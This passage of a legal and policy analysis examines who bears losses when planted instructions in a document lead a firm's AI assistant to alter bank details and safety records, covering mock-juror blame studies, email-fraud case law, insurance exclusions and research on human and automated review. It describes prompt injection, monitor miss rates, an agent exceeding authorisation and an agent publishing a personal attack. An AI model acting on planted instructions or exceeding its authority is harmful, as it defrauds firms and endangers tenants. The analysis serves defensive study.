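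About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their cases. They did so more often for the data loss (37% of responses) than for the weight-loss plan (under 10%). One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

When the AI was no longer an option, participants had to assign its share of the blame to someone else. The researchers compared the new percentages with a benchmark in which the company takes over the AI's entire share. By this measure, some of the AI's blame went to the victim, the user or both in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. This counts even participants who scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for such scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 27% of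 responses.

Three participants show the difference. Each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another chose 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user, which scales up their original shares proportionally and counts only under the looser measure. The third chose 25%, 30% and 45%, so the company's share fell even though the AI no longer had one.

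Such a shift could cost the poisoned tenant money. Under several liability, if the firm were insolvent and ten points moved from the developer to the clerk, the developer would owe 40,000 euros instead of 60,000.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties who carelessly deployed or used generative AI cause a single, indivisible harm. The tenant could then collect all the damages from the developer even if jurors had moved some of its blame to the clerk. The researchers acknowledge that the rule would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses.

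The third phase gives some reassurance that jurors wouldn't find a rich company 1% at fault just to make it pay. After participants learned a rule that changes who pays at a certain percentage of fault, only 10 of 258 responses crossed that percentage, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without such a threshold. But one participant lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

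The proposal needs an exception for employees. As worded, it covers anyone who used generative AI without reasonable care, so a clerk with 10% of the fault could owe the tenant all 200,000 euros. The employer would normally pay, but could not if it were insolvent.

The experiment is better evidence that people can shift blame than of how often they would do so in court. Participants read short descriptions, heard no lawyers or witnesses and did not deliberate together. No comparison group kept the option of blaming the AI, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their percentages anyway on a second attempt. None of the four cases involved planted instructions or an employee who approves a batch of edits.

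### Payments diverted by hacked email

The firm still owes the contractor the 400,000 euros that were stolen, unless the contractor did something that shifts the loss. In cases about hacked email, American courts have considered what conduct might do that.

In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Ohio law to a sale of twenty Ford Explorers between two car dealers. A hacker had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager, used it to ask the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of by cheque, and diverted some of the buyer's replies so that the manager didn't see them. The buyer sent about $736,000 to the hacker's bank account and collected the cars.

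The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again simply because the seller had never received the money. The appeals court reversed, holding that the party best placed to prevent the fraud should bear the loss and that a trial was needed to determine "whether and to what degree each party is responsible". The seller had left its email open to attack, and the buyer had sent a large sum to an unfamiliar company's account in another state without calling first. If both had been careless, the trial court could divide the loss between them.

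The appeals court relied partly on two earlier cases in which one side bore the whole loss. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), hackers got into the email of both the buyer and the seller of twelve trucks, and the buyer sent $570,000 to the wrong account. The judge found neither side careless about its email, but the buyer lost because it had not checked new bank details that conflicted with the old ones. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a claimant's lawyer learned that somebody was trying to divert a $63,000 settlement and did not warn the other side. Two days later, the other side's lawyers sent the money to the fraudster. The judge held that the other side did not have to pay again.

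The court in *Beau Townsend* also discussed a 1945 Ohio case about a car park that its operator had left unattended. A teenager posed as the attendant, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. The operator could be liable because its carelessness had made the boy look like its employee. A business that leaves its email unsecured may likewise be liable for what an impostor writes from its account. But the appeals court was unsure whether Ohio still followed the car park case. It also did not recommend its own opinion for full publication, which limits the opinion's weight as precedent.

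The property firm's loss therefore depends on how the fraudster obtained or forged the document. If he copied the contractor's letterhead without touching its systems, the contractor did nothing wrong and the firm has to pay the full 400,000 euros again. If he instead sent the document from the contractor's own email account, and the contractor had known for a week that the account had been hacked, a court that followed *Beau Townsend* might assign the contractor 25% of the loss. The firm would then owe 300,000 euros.

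The firm would still be in much the same position as the buyer in *Arrow*, because a new account number was a good reason to call and check it. The contractor could also argue that the firm had chosen to let a program act on documents from strangers.

Either side may be unable to prove how the fraud began. In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC*, an impostor persuaded a concrete company to change a supplier's mailing address, and the supplier went unpaid for six months. Each company said the other had been hacked. The trial judge said, "We do not know how the imposter got in." If someone kept a log of what the assistant read, it could settle such a dispute.

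The firm might also argue that the developer was best placed to prevent the fraud. That may be true, but the argument works best when no contract covers the risk, and the developer's standard terms do cover it. In *Beau Townsend*, by contrast, neither dealer's agreement set out who would bear such a loss, as the law firm Frantz Ward (2018) pointed out.

### Which policies might pay

The firm's own insurance may be a better source of money than any of these claims, but no single traditional policy clearly covers all three losses. A crime policy is the most likely to cover the stolen 400,000 euros. The D&O Diary (2018) quotes a typical clause, which covers direct loss from using a computer "to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money.

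The insurer could object that the assistant only changed a record and that the firm's staff then chose to pay. An insurer lost a similar argument in the Sixth Circuit's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co.* (2018). An American Tooling employee had made several payments, including one of $482,640, to an impostor posing by email as a Chinese supplier. The court held that computer fraud had directly caused the loss. American Tooling had paid the real supplier about half of the debt and agreed with it that the rest would depend on the insurance claim. The property firm could offer its contractor a similar compromise. Many crime policies now set a separate, much lower limit for payments that staff are tricked into making, so the firm may recover only part of the money.

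Cyber insurance often pays to restore data, which would cover the 50,000 euros. But most cyber policies are written for losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access, and an assistant can cause a loss while using access the company gave it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurer Armilla, said the harder claims are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Prompt injection partly fits this description, because there is an attacker but nobody steals a password. The firm should ask its insurer to state in the policy that planted instructions count as a security event.

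General liability insurance covers injuries to outsiders, so it would normally pay the tenant's 200,000-euro claim. The standard American policy also covers some promises to pay for another company's liability for such injuries, which could include the firm's indemnity to the developer. If a customer sued the developer over a financial loss, the developer would more likely rely on professional insurance, usually "technology errors and omissions" cover.

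### What the 2026 exclusions remove

Until recently, these policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" coverage to the way ordinary policies once covered hacking losses by accident. Insurers responded to those losses with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and are now doing the same for AI, but faster.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard American policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

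- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

If the property firm's policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay the tenant's claim, but CG 40 48 would not remove cover for it. CG 35 08 could hurt a developer with a separate product liability policy, because bodily injury is the main loss an outsider can sue the developer for.

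The forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI, which the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines as a trained, machine-based system or model that can create content or responses. An assistant built on a language model easily fits that definition. Whether the poisoning arose out of the assistant is more debatable. Many American courts require only a loose causal connection for "arising out of", and the assistant closed the inspection, but the firm would argue that a faulty boiler poisoned the tenant.

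A Californian firm could cite *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). A man who had filed down the trigger of his pistol drove over rough ground, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the court held that the insurer had to pay because the altered trigger was an independent cause. The property firm would need a similar cause unrelated to the assistant, such as bad maintenance. If the firm's only mistake was to trust the false entry, the exclusion in its own policy probably applies.

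Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the new exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, said in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurance broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear in policies. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but his company sells cover for the losses they exclude.

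Other exclusions are broader. Berkley, a large American insurer, has one for professional, directors' and fiduciary policies that applies to AI use "by any person or entity", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the agents' association Big "I". That wording would cover a supplier's AI as well as the policyholder's own. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, and advises businesses to negotiate such clauses. A property manager that buys insurance through a broker has a better chance of negotiating changes to its policy than to OpenAI's terms.

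### Insurance sold for AI agents

New policies are starting to fill some of these gaps. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, will sell one to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it pays after an "AI Incident", which can include "adversarial manipulation" of an AI tool. It may cover money lost through manipulation, the cost of investigating the incident and restoring operations, and claims for bodily injury caused by an autonomous digital action.

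On paper, that coverage matches the property firm's three losses unusually well, but an insurer might argue that the edit was not autonomous because the clerk approved it. The firm's better argument would be that the policy also covers injury resulting from "reliance on AI output". The firm would need to read the limits and exclusions before relying on either provision.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will consider how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority it gives them and what controls it uses. A firm whose assistant can change bank details on its own might therefore pay more or be refused cover. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, outside the states' ordinary licensing system for insurers. State guarantee funds generally do not pay claims on such policies if the insurer fails.

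Testudo's policy covers outsiders' financial losses and injuries caused by AI outputs, but the company does not yet insure developers. AIUC, a start-up profiled by Fortune (2025), insures both vendors and customers. Before insuring an agent, it has independent auditors try to make the agent leak data or act dangerously, and it charges less for safer systems. The lower price could give a developer a direct financial reason to make its agent resist planted instructions, a reason that the developer's liability cap and its customers' indemnities do not provide.

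Insurers have little experience to base their prices on. Li, an actuary, points out that agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did. Lyons adds that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. Fraudsters could send the same planted text to every customer of a popular assistant, and an insurer covering many of those customers would face all their claims at once.

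An insurer that pays the property firm can usually take over the firm's claim against the developer. It gets no better rights than the firm had, so after paying 450,000 euros for the stolen money and the damaged records, it could recover at most 60,000.

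## How reliably people catch harmful edits before approving them

The developer and the firm both say the clerk should have caught the false edits, and contract terms instructing customers to verify outputs are based on the assumption that a person in the clerk's position could. Recent experiments test that assumption, mostly with programmers, whose assistants may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

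### How often people say yes

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans.

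Many users turn off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, so some of them may have replaced approving each action with interrupting. The property firm's clerk can't interrupt the assistant, because the batch arrives finished.

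*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often review fails, but they do show that some users who approved a harmful action had too little information to judge it.

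### Tests with a planted danger

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to see whether people refuse dangerous requests. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. But even if programmers at work caught such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

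*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that their assistant has been manipulated. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, and assistants that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen a single notice at the start, 8.6% answered yes or unsure. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

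Participants with technical expertise did no better than the rest. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups. Noticing something odd is also different from refusing an edit, and nobody asked these participants to act as reviewers.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, which is close to the property-firm case, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from supplier invoices, but text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to prepare a file of raw invoice data instead.

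Each volunteer saw one of four screens. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Showing exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth screen arranged the same facts around the consequence of approving, which lowered it to 24.2%. The last drop could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. The screens that reduced approval of forbidden requests also made volunteers slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones.

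Even with the best screen, about one forbidden request in four got through. These volunteers had two advantages over a clerk at work, because they knew that their task was to judge requests and half of the requests they saw were bad.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's suggestions. Even a conscientious reviewer can show it by assuming the work is probably right and then looking for evidence that confirms it.

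In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what a program's result should look like. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was roughly four out of five in both cases. Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

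Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington found a similar problem with an agent that searches the web (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In one of their three small studies, twelve people judged the agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the final study, an improved screen helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

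A plausible process could mislead the clerk in the same way, because the assistant is supposed to read a contractor's document and then update that contractor's bank details.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 programmers checked the work of an agent that sometimes wrote code that passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. In 65 of 71 tasks with such a defect, the programmer made some further check, but the defect survived in most of those 65. Often the check was too general to reveal it, and in five tasks the programmer produced evidence of the defect without recognising it. When programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so asking the clerk "are you sure?" would probably do little to catch harmful edits.

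### Habituation

People also pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. A batch of 140 edits is nearly three times as long as 50 requests, although the clerk sees the edits in a list rather than as a series of interruptions.

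Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline over months of real work. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%.

Reviewers may have rightly trusted the agents' code more because it improved. Yu and colleagues can't exclude this because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They prefer habituation partly because the reviewers who became most lenient also cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the period, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

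Workload may contribute too. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the volume of AI-written code led to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews.

A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

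### Rare targets

Even a reviewer who is neither trusting nor tired may miss a harmful edit, because people often miss things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images of luggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease.

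*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that even trained radiologists and airport screeners are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many misses happen because the searcher never looked directly at the target.

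Suppose the property firm's assistant prepares 200 batches a year, containing 28,000 edits, and one batch is bad. Counting only the two edits that cause the losses, the false account number and the closed boiler inspection, one edit in 14,000 is harmful. That is 140 times rarer than the 1% targets in Wolfe's experiment. If the clerk thinks in terms of whole batches, the rate is one in 200, which is close to breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

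Checking a list of edits differs from checking an X-ray, so the clerk's miss rate can't be taken directly from these experiments. The assistant's ordinary mistakes might also keep the clerk alert, though perhaps mainly to similar mistakes, such as misspelt street names.

### The clerk's 140 edits

If the clerk spends 30 seconds on each edit, the batch takes 70 minutes. Suppose the clerk has a 70% chance of catching each of the two harmful edits, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other. The chance of catching both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the clerk misses at least one 51% of the time.

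All of these inputs are assumptions. A catch rate of 70% is a little below what volunteers achieved with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were bad. It is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The table shows how much the results depend on the catch rate.

| Chance of catching each edit | At least one slips through | Both slip through |
|---|---|---|
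| 13.6% | 98% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 51% | 9% |
| 90% | 19% | 1% |

The risk of harm also depends on what the clerk does after finding a false edit. If the clerk corrects that line and approves the rest, the 51% figure applies. If the clerk holds the whole batch until someone investigates, harm follows only when the clerk misses both edits, which happens 9% of the time.

The 9% chance of missing both edits is probably too low, because a tired or hurried clerk is likely to miss both. If the clerk always caught both or missed both, the chance would be 30%. Even so, stopping the batch whenever one edit looks suspicious takes almost no effort and could prevent a large share of the losses.

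Reviewing 200 batches at 30 seconds an edit takes 233 hours a year. Finding the two harmful edits by comparing every edit with its source documents, at two minutes each, would take 933 hours, more than half of a full-time job.

### When review works

People do better when they have less to review. In a pilot for the study by Kaufman and Murali, programmers began to lose attention after ten items. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans also suggests that people use their judgment when they face one meaningful question instead of many small ones. If the firm separated changes to bank details and safety records from the other edits, the clerk might have three to examine instead of 140. The clerk could then compare all three with their source documents in six minutes.

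The screen should also show what an edit will change. A clerk who sees the old account number beside the new one, with the document that prompted the change, has much less to work out. The closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where giving people more information and arranging it more clearly more than halved the approval of forbidden requests. It also roughly doubled the time per decision, from 16 seconds to 33, which is manageable for three edits but not for 140.

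Expertise helped in some studies but not in others. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues found no advantage for technical experts, but their participants were trying to complete a task, not looking for faults. For the clerk, knowing the contractors and their usual paperwork may matter more than knowing about AI.

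Programmers who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that the others would have found it with five more minutes.

Feedback looks more promising. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers how their solutions had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Every programmer received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students worked with an assistant whose code often contained deliberate bugs. Their next attempt succeeded more often after one of these bugs than after a failure caused by their own prompt. But the students had been told to expect mistakes, and the software showed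 them which tests had failed. The study therefore measured how well people repair an error once they have been alerted to it, not how well they notice one unaided, as a clerk checking a false account number would have to.

Remedies for missing rare targets have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only one helped: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets improved detection, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A firm could adapt the first method by adding harmless test errors to batches and telling the clerk afterwards which ones they had missed. The benefit may be limited, since *Comparing Breast Screening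 Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. Two clerks who each catch 70% of harmful edits would together catch 91%, and the chance of missing at least one of two harmful edits would fall from 51% to 17%. In practice, they may overlook the same things, or each may rely on the other. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed, including having two searchers work together.

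Telephoning the contractor on a known number is a better form of independent confirmation. If the firm requires this call for every new account number, it can reveal the fraud even when the clerk suspects nothing. A similar call to the heating engineer would expose the false boiler entry.

### Checking by a second model

In Claude Code, a second model can now approve or block risky actions in place of the user. This checker receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed action, but not the documents the assistant has read, so text planted in those documents does not reach it directly. The checker blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers.

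The testers would have added very little to the checker, since they had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through. That is about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, which suggests that people and models find some of the same cases difficult. A firm therefore can't assume that human and automated reviews fail independently.

In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that the checker is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reviews every action carefully. After later improvements, its miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

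In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the checker on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without it, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

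Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each piece of data came from and compares every action with the user's restrictions, without using a language model as the checker. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89%) and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, its detection rate fell from 86% to 64% when the records of those steps were incomplete.

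An AI reviewer also catches more errors when it can look up more facts. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts with planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It also checked much less when the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%. A firm that tells its AI reviewer that attacks almost never happen may get a less thorough review.

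For the property firm, false alarms matter as much as misses. If Claude Code's checker had the same error rates on contractor records, which nobody has shown, it would wrongly flag about 112 of the firm's 28,000 edits a year. The clerk would examine roughly 114 flagged edits instead of all 28,000, and about one in 60 would be harmful instead of one in 14,000. At two minutes per edit, this would take less than four hours a year. At the false-alert rate of Hossain and colleagues' monitor, the clerk would have nearly 1,200 flagged edits to examine.

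If the clerk reviews only flagged edits and can still approve them, the firm catches a harmful edit only when the checker flags it and the clerk then rejects it. With catch rates of 89% for the checker and 70% for the clerk, that happens 62% of the time, which is worse than the clerk's 70% alone. The clerk would have to catch at least 79% of the flagged harmful edits to match that 70%. This is plausible because the clerk has fewer edits to review, but the firm could avoid relying on it by blocking each flagged edit until the contractor or engineer confirms it.

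## Whether the law can place the duty to review on users

A court could accept that reviewers miss many false edits and still hold the clerk responsible for missing one, because the standard of care in negligence law is sometimes higher than a person can meet. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third driving lesson to the standard of a competent driver, partly because drivers must carry insurance. Whether the clerk has a duty therefore depends on more than detection rates, including who would be owed that duty and who decided how the review would work.

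### Three duties behind one approval

The firm's contract with the developer may require the firm to have somebody review the 140 edits that the clerk approves. If the firm breaks that duty, it may lose a claim against the developer or owe an indemnity. The clerk is not a party to the contract, and the tenant's rights don't depend on it.

The clerk owes the firm a separate duty to follow its reasonable instructions, including an instruction to check the batch. The firm may discipline a clerk who ignores the instruction, but it can rarely recover its losses from an employee. The firm is still responsible to the tenant after giving the instruction, because an employer is liable for its employees' careless work. The instruction may even count against the firm if the manager who told the clerk to check every edit also wanted the batch finished in ten minutes.

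The duty of care to outsiders comes from the general law, and a court decides what that duty requires. A developer can't impose that duty on the clerk by writing in its terms that users must verify outputs.

Suppose a manager tells the clerk to approve the batch unread because payments are due, and the clerk does so. The firm has probably broken its contract with the developer, and both the firm and the clerk may have been careless towards the tenant. The firm's agreement to review everything may give the developer an answer to the firm's claim, but not to the tenant's.

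### The case for making users review

The end user often knows things no developer could know. A clerk, for example, may remember that a contractor has used the same bank for ten years, or that no engineer visited the building this week. The user also knows what the task was meant to achieve and can see the result before it takes effect. A user who saves two hours by delegating work can reasonably spend a few minutes checking it.

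People also tend to take less care when somebody else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A user with nothing at stake might approve anything. The security writer Schneier (2026) makes a similar argument about companies in *AI and Liability*. If a business had to pay for its employees' mistakes but not for the same mistakes made by its AI, it would have a reason to replace accountable people with software. That argument supports holding the deploying firm liable, but it has little bearing on whether its employees should be.

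Users have the least excuse when they also chose the assistant and set its permissions. Yao describes a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it appeared. Nobody else had imposed that arrangement. A self-employed property manager who connects an assistant to the supplier file and lets it run unchecked is in much the same position, but the clerk made none of those choices.

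### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts already hold lawyers to a duty to review AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without reading the cases. A federal judge in New York saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still ensure that their filings are accurate. The judge made both lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a 5,000-dollar penalty.

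The duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a signed document to the court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The lawyers in *Mata* failed to check the invented cases, then kept defending them after their opponent and the court had questioned them. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

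*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) is closer to the clerk's situation. Eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist, and a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used an AI tool $3,000. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, though they had only let their signatures go on the motion without checking it.

Other courts have looked beyond the individual lawyer to the organisation. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a judicial officer in California ordered two law firms to pay about 31,000 dollars over false citations produced with AI, and chose not to penalise any individual lawyer. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), England's High Court told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures to prevent such filings. It warned that future hearings would examine whether they had done so.

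### Why approving a batch is different

Mata's lawyers needed to check only a handful of cases. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes and usually gives a clear answer from a source independent of ChatGPT. Yao observes that ordinary source-checking was enough to expose the fake cases.

The same method could mislead the clerk. If the fraudster's document openly gives a new account number, a careful clerk who compares the edit with the document will find that they match. The comparison would work better for the boiler inspection, because nothing in the visible part of a contractor's letter would explain why the assistant had closed the inspection. But the clerk would have to notice that one entry among 140 needed an explanation.

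The lawyers had also chosen to use ChatGPT, were trained to judge legal sources, and could have refused to sign. Nobody had planted text to deceive them. A clerk who refuses to approve a batch may hold up the firm's payments and have to justify the delay to a manager.

The American mortgage crisis is a better comparison for bulk approval. An employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one for every minute he worked. He had not personally checked the facts in them. In 2012, five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, reached a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities over this practice, known as "robo-signing", and other abuses. The companies paid because signing documents unread had become routine. The best-known prison sentence was given to Lorraine Brown, who had run a document-processing company.

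### The moral crumple zone

A clerk with a duty to catch planted instructions may not be able to see them, since an attacker can hide text in a document that looks ordinary on screen. The clerk also has limited time and did not choose the assistant, its permissions or the layout of the approval page. Making the clerk responsible would do little to prevent further attacks and would give the people who could change the design less reason to do so.

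The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

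One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close a valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. A clerk who reads "inspection complete" has a similar problem, because the entry proves only that the assistant wrote those words.

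A death in Arizona shows how the idea applies when the operator really was careless. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

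Elish's account of where blame tends to go doesn't settle who deserves it. Vasquez could be at fault and also take blame that belonged to her employer. But Elish's concept is a good reason to distrust the argument that the last person to touch a process must have caused the loss, especially since some mock jurors shifted an AI's share of the blame to its user or the victim.

### Inattentive users and recital 31

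European product liability law already takes into account that users' attention will lapse. Under Recital 31 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a warning can't make a defective product safe, and a court has to consider foreseeable misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration.

The office equivalent is a clerk whose attention fades by the ninetieth edit. If the developer argues that the assistant was safe as long as somebody reviewed its work, the tenant can answer that the developer should have designed it for a reviewer whose attention sometimes lapses. Under Recital 30, the court should also consider the needs of the product's intended users, here property clerks with no training in computer security.

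These recitals matter only to the tenant's product liability claim, so they don't decide whether the firm may discipline the clerk.

### The Munich ruling against Google

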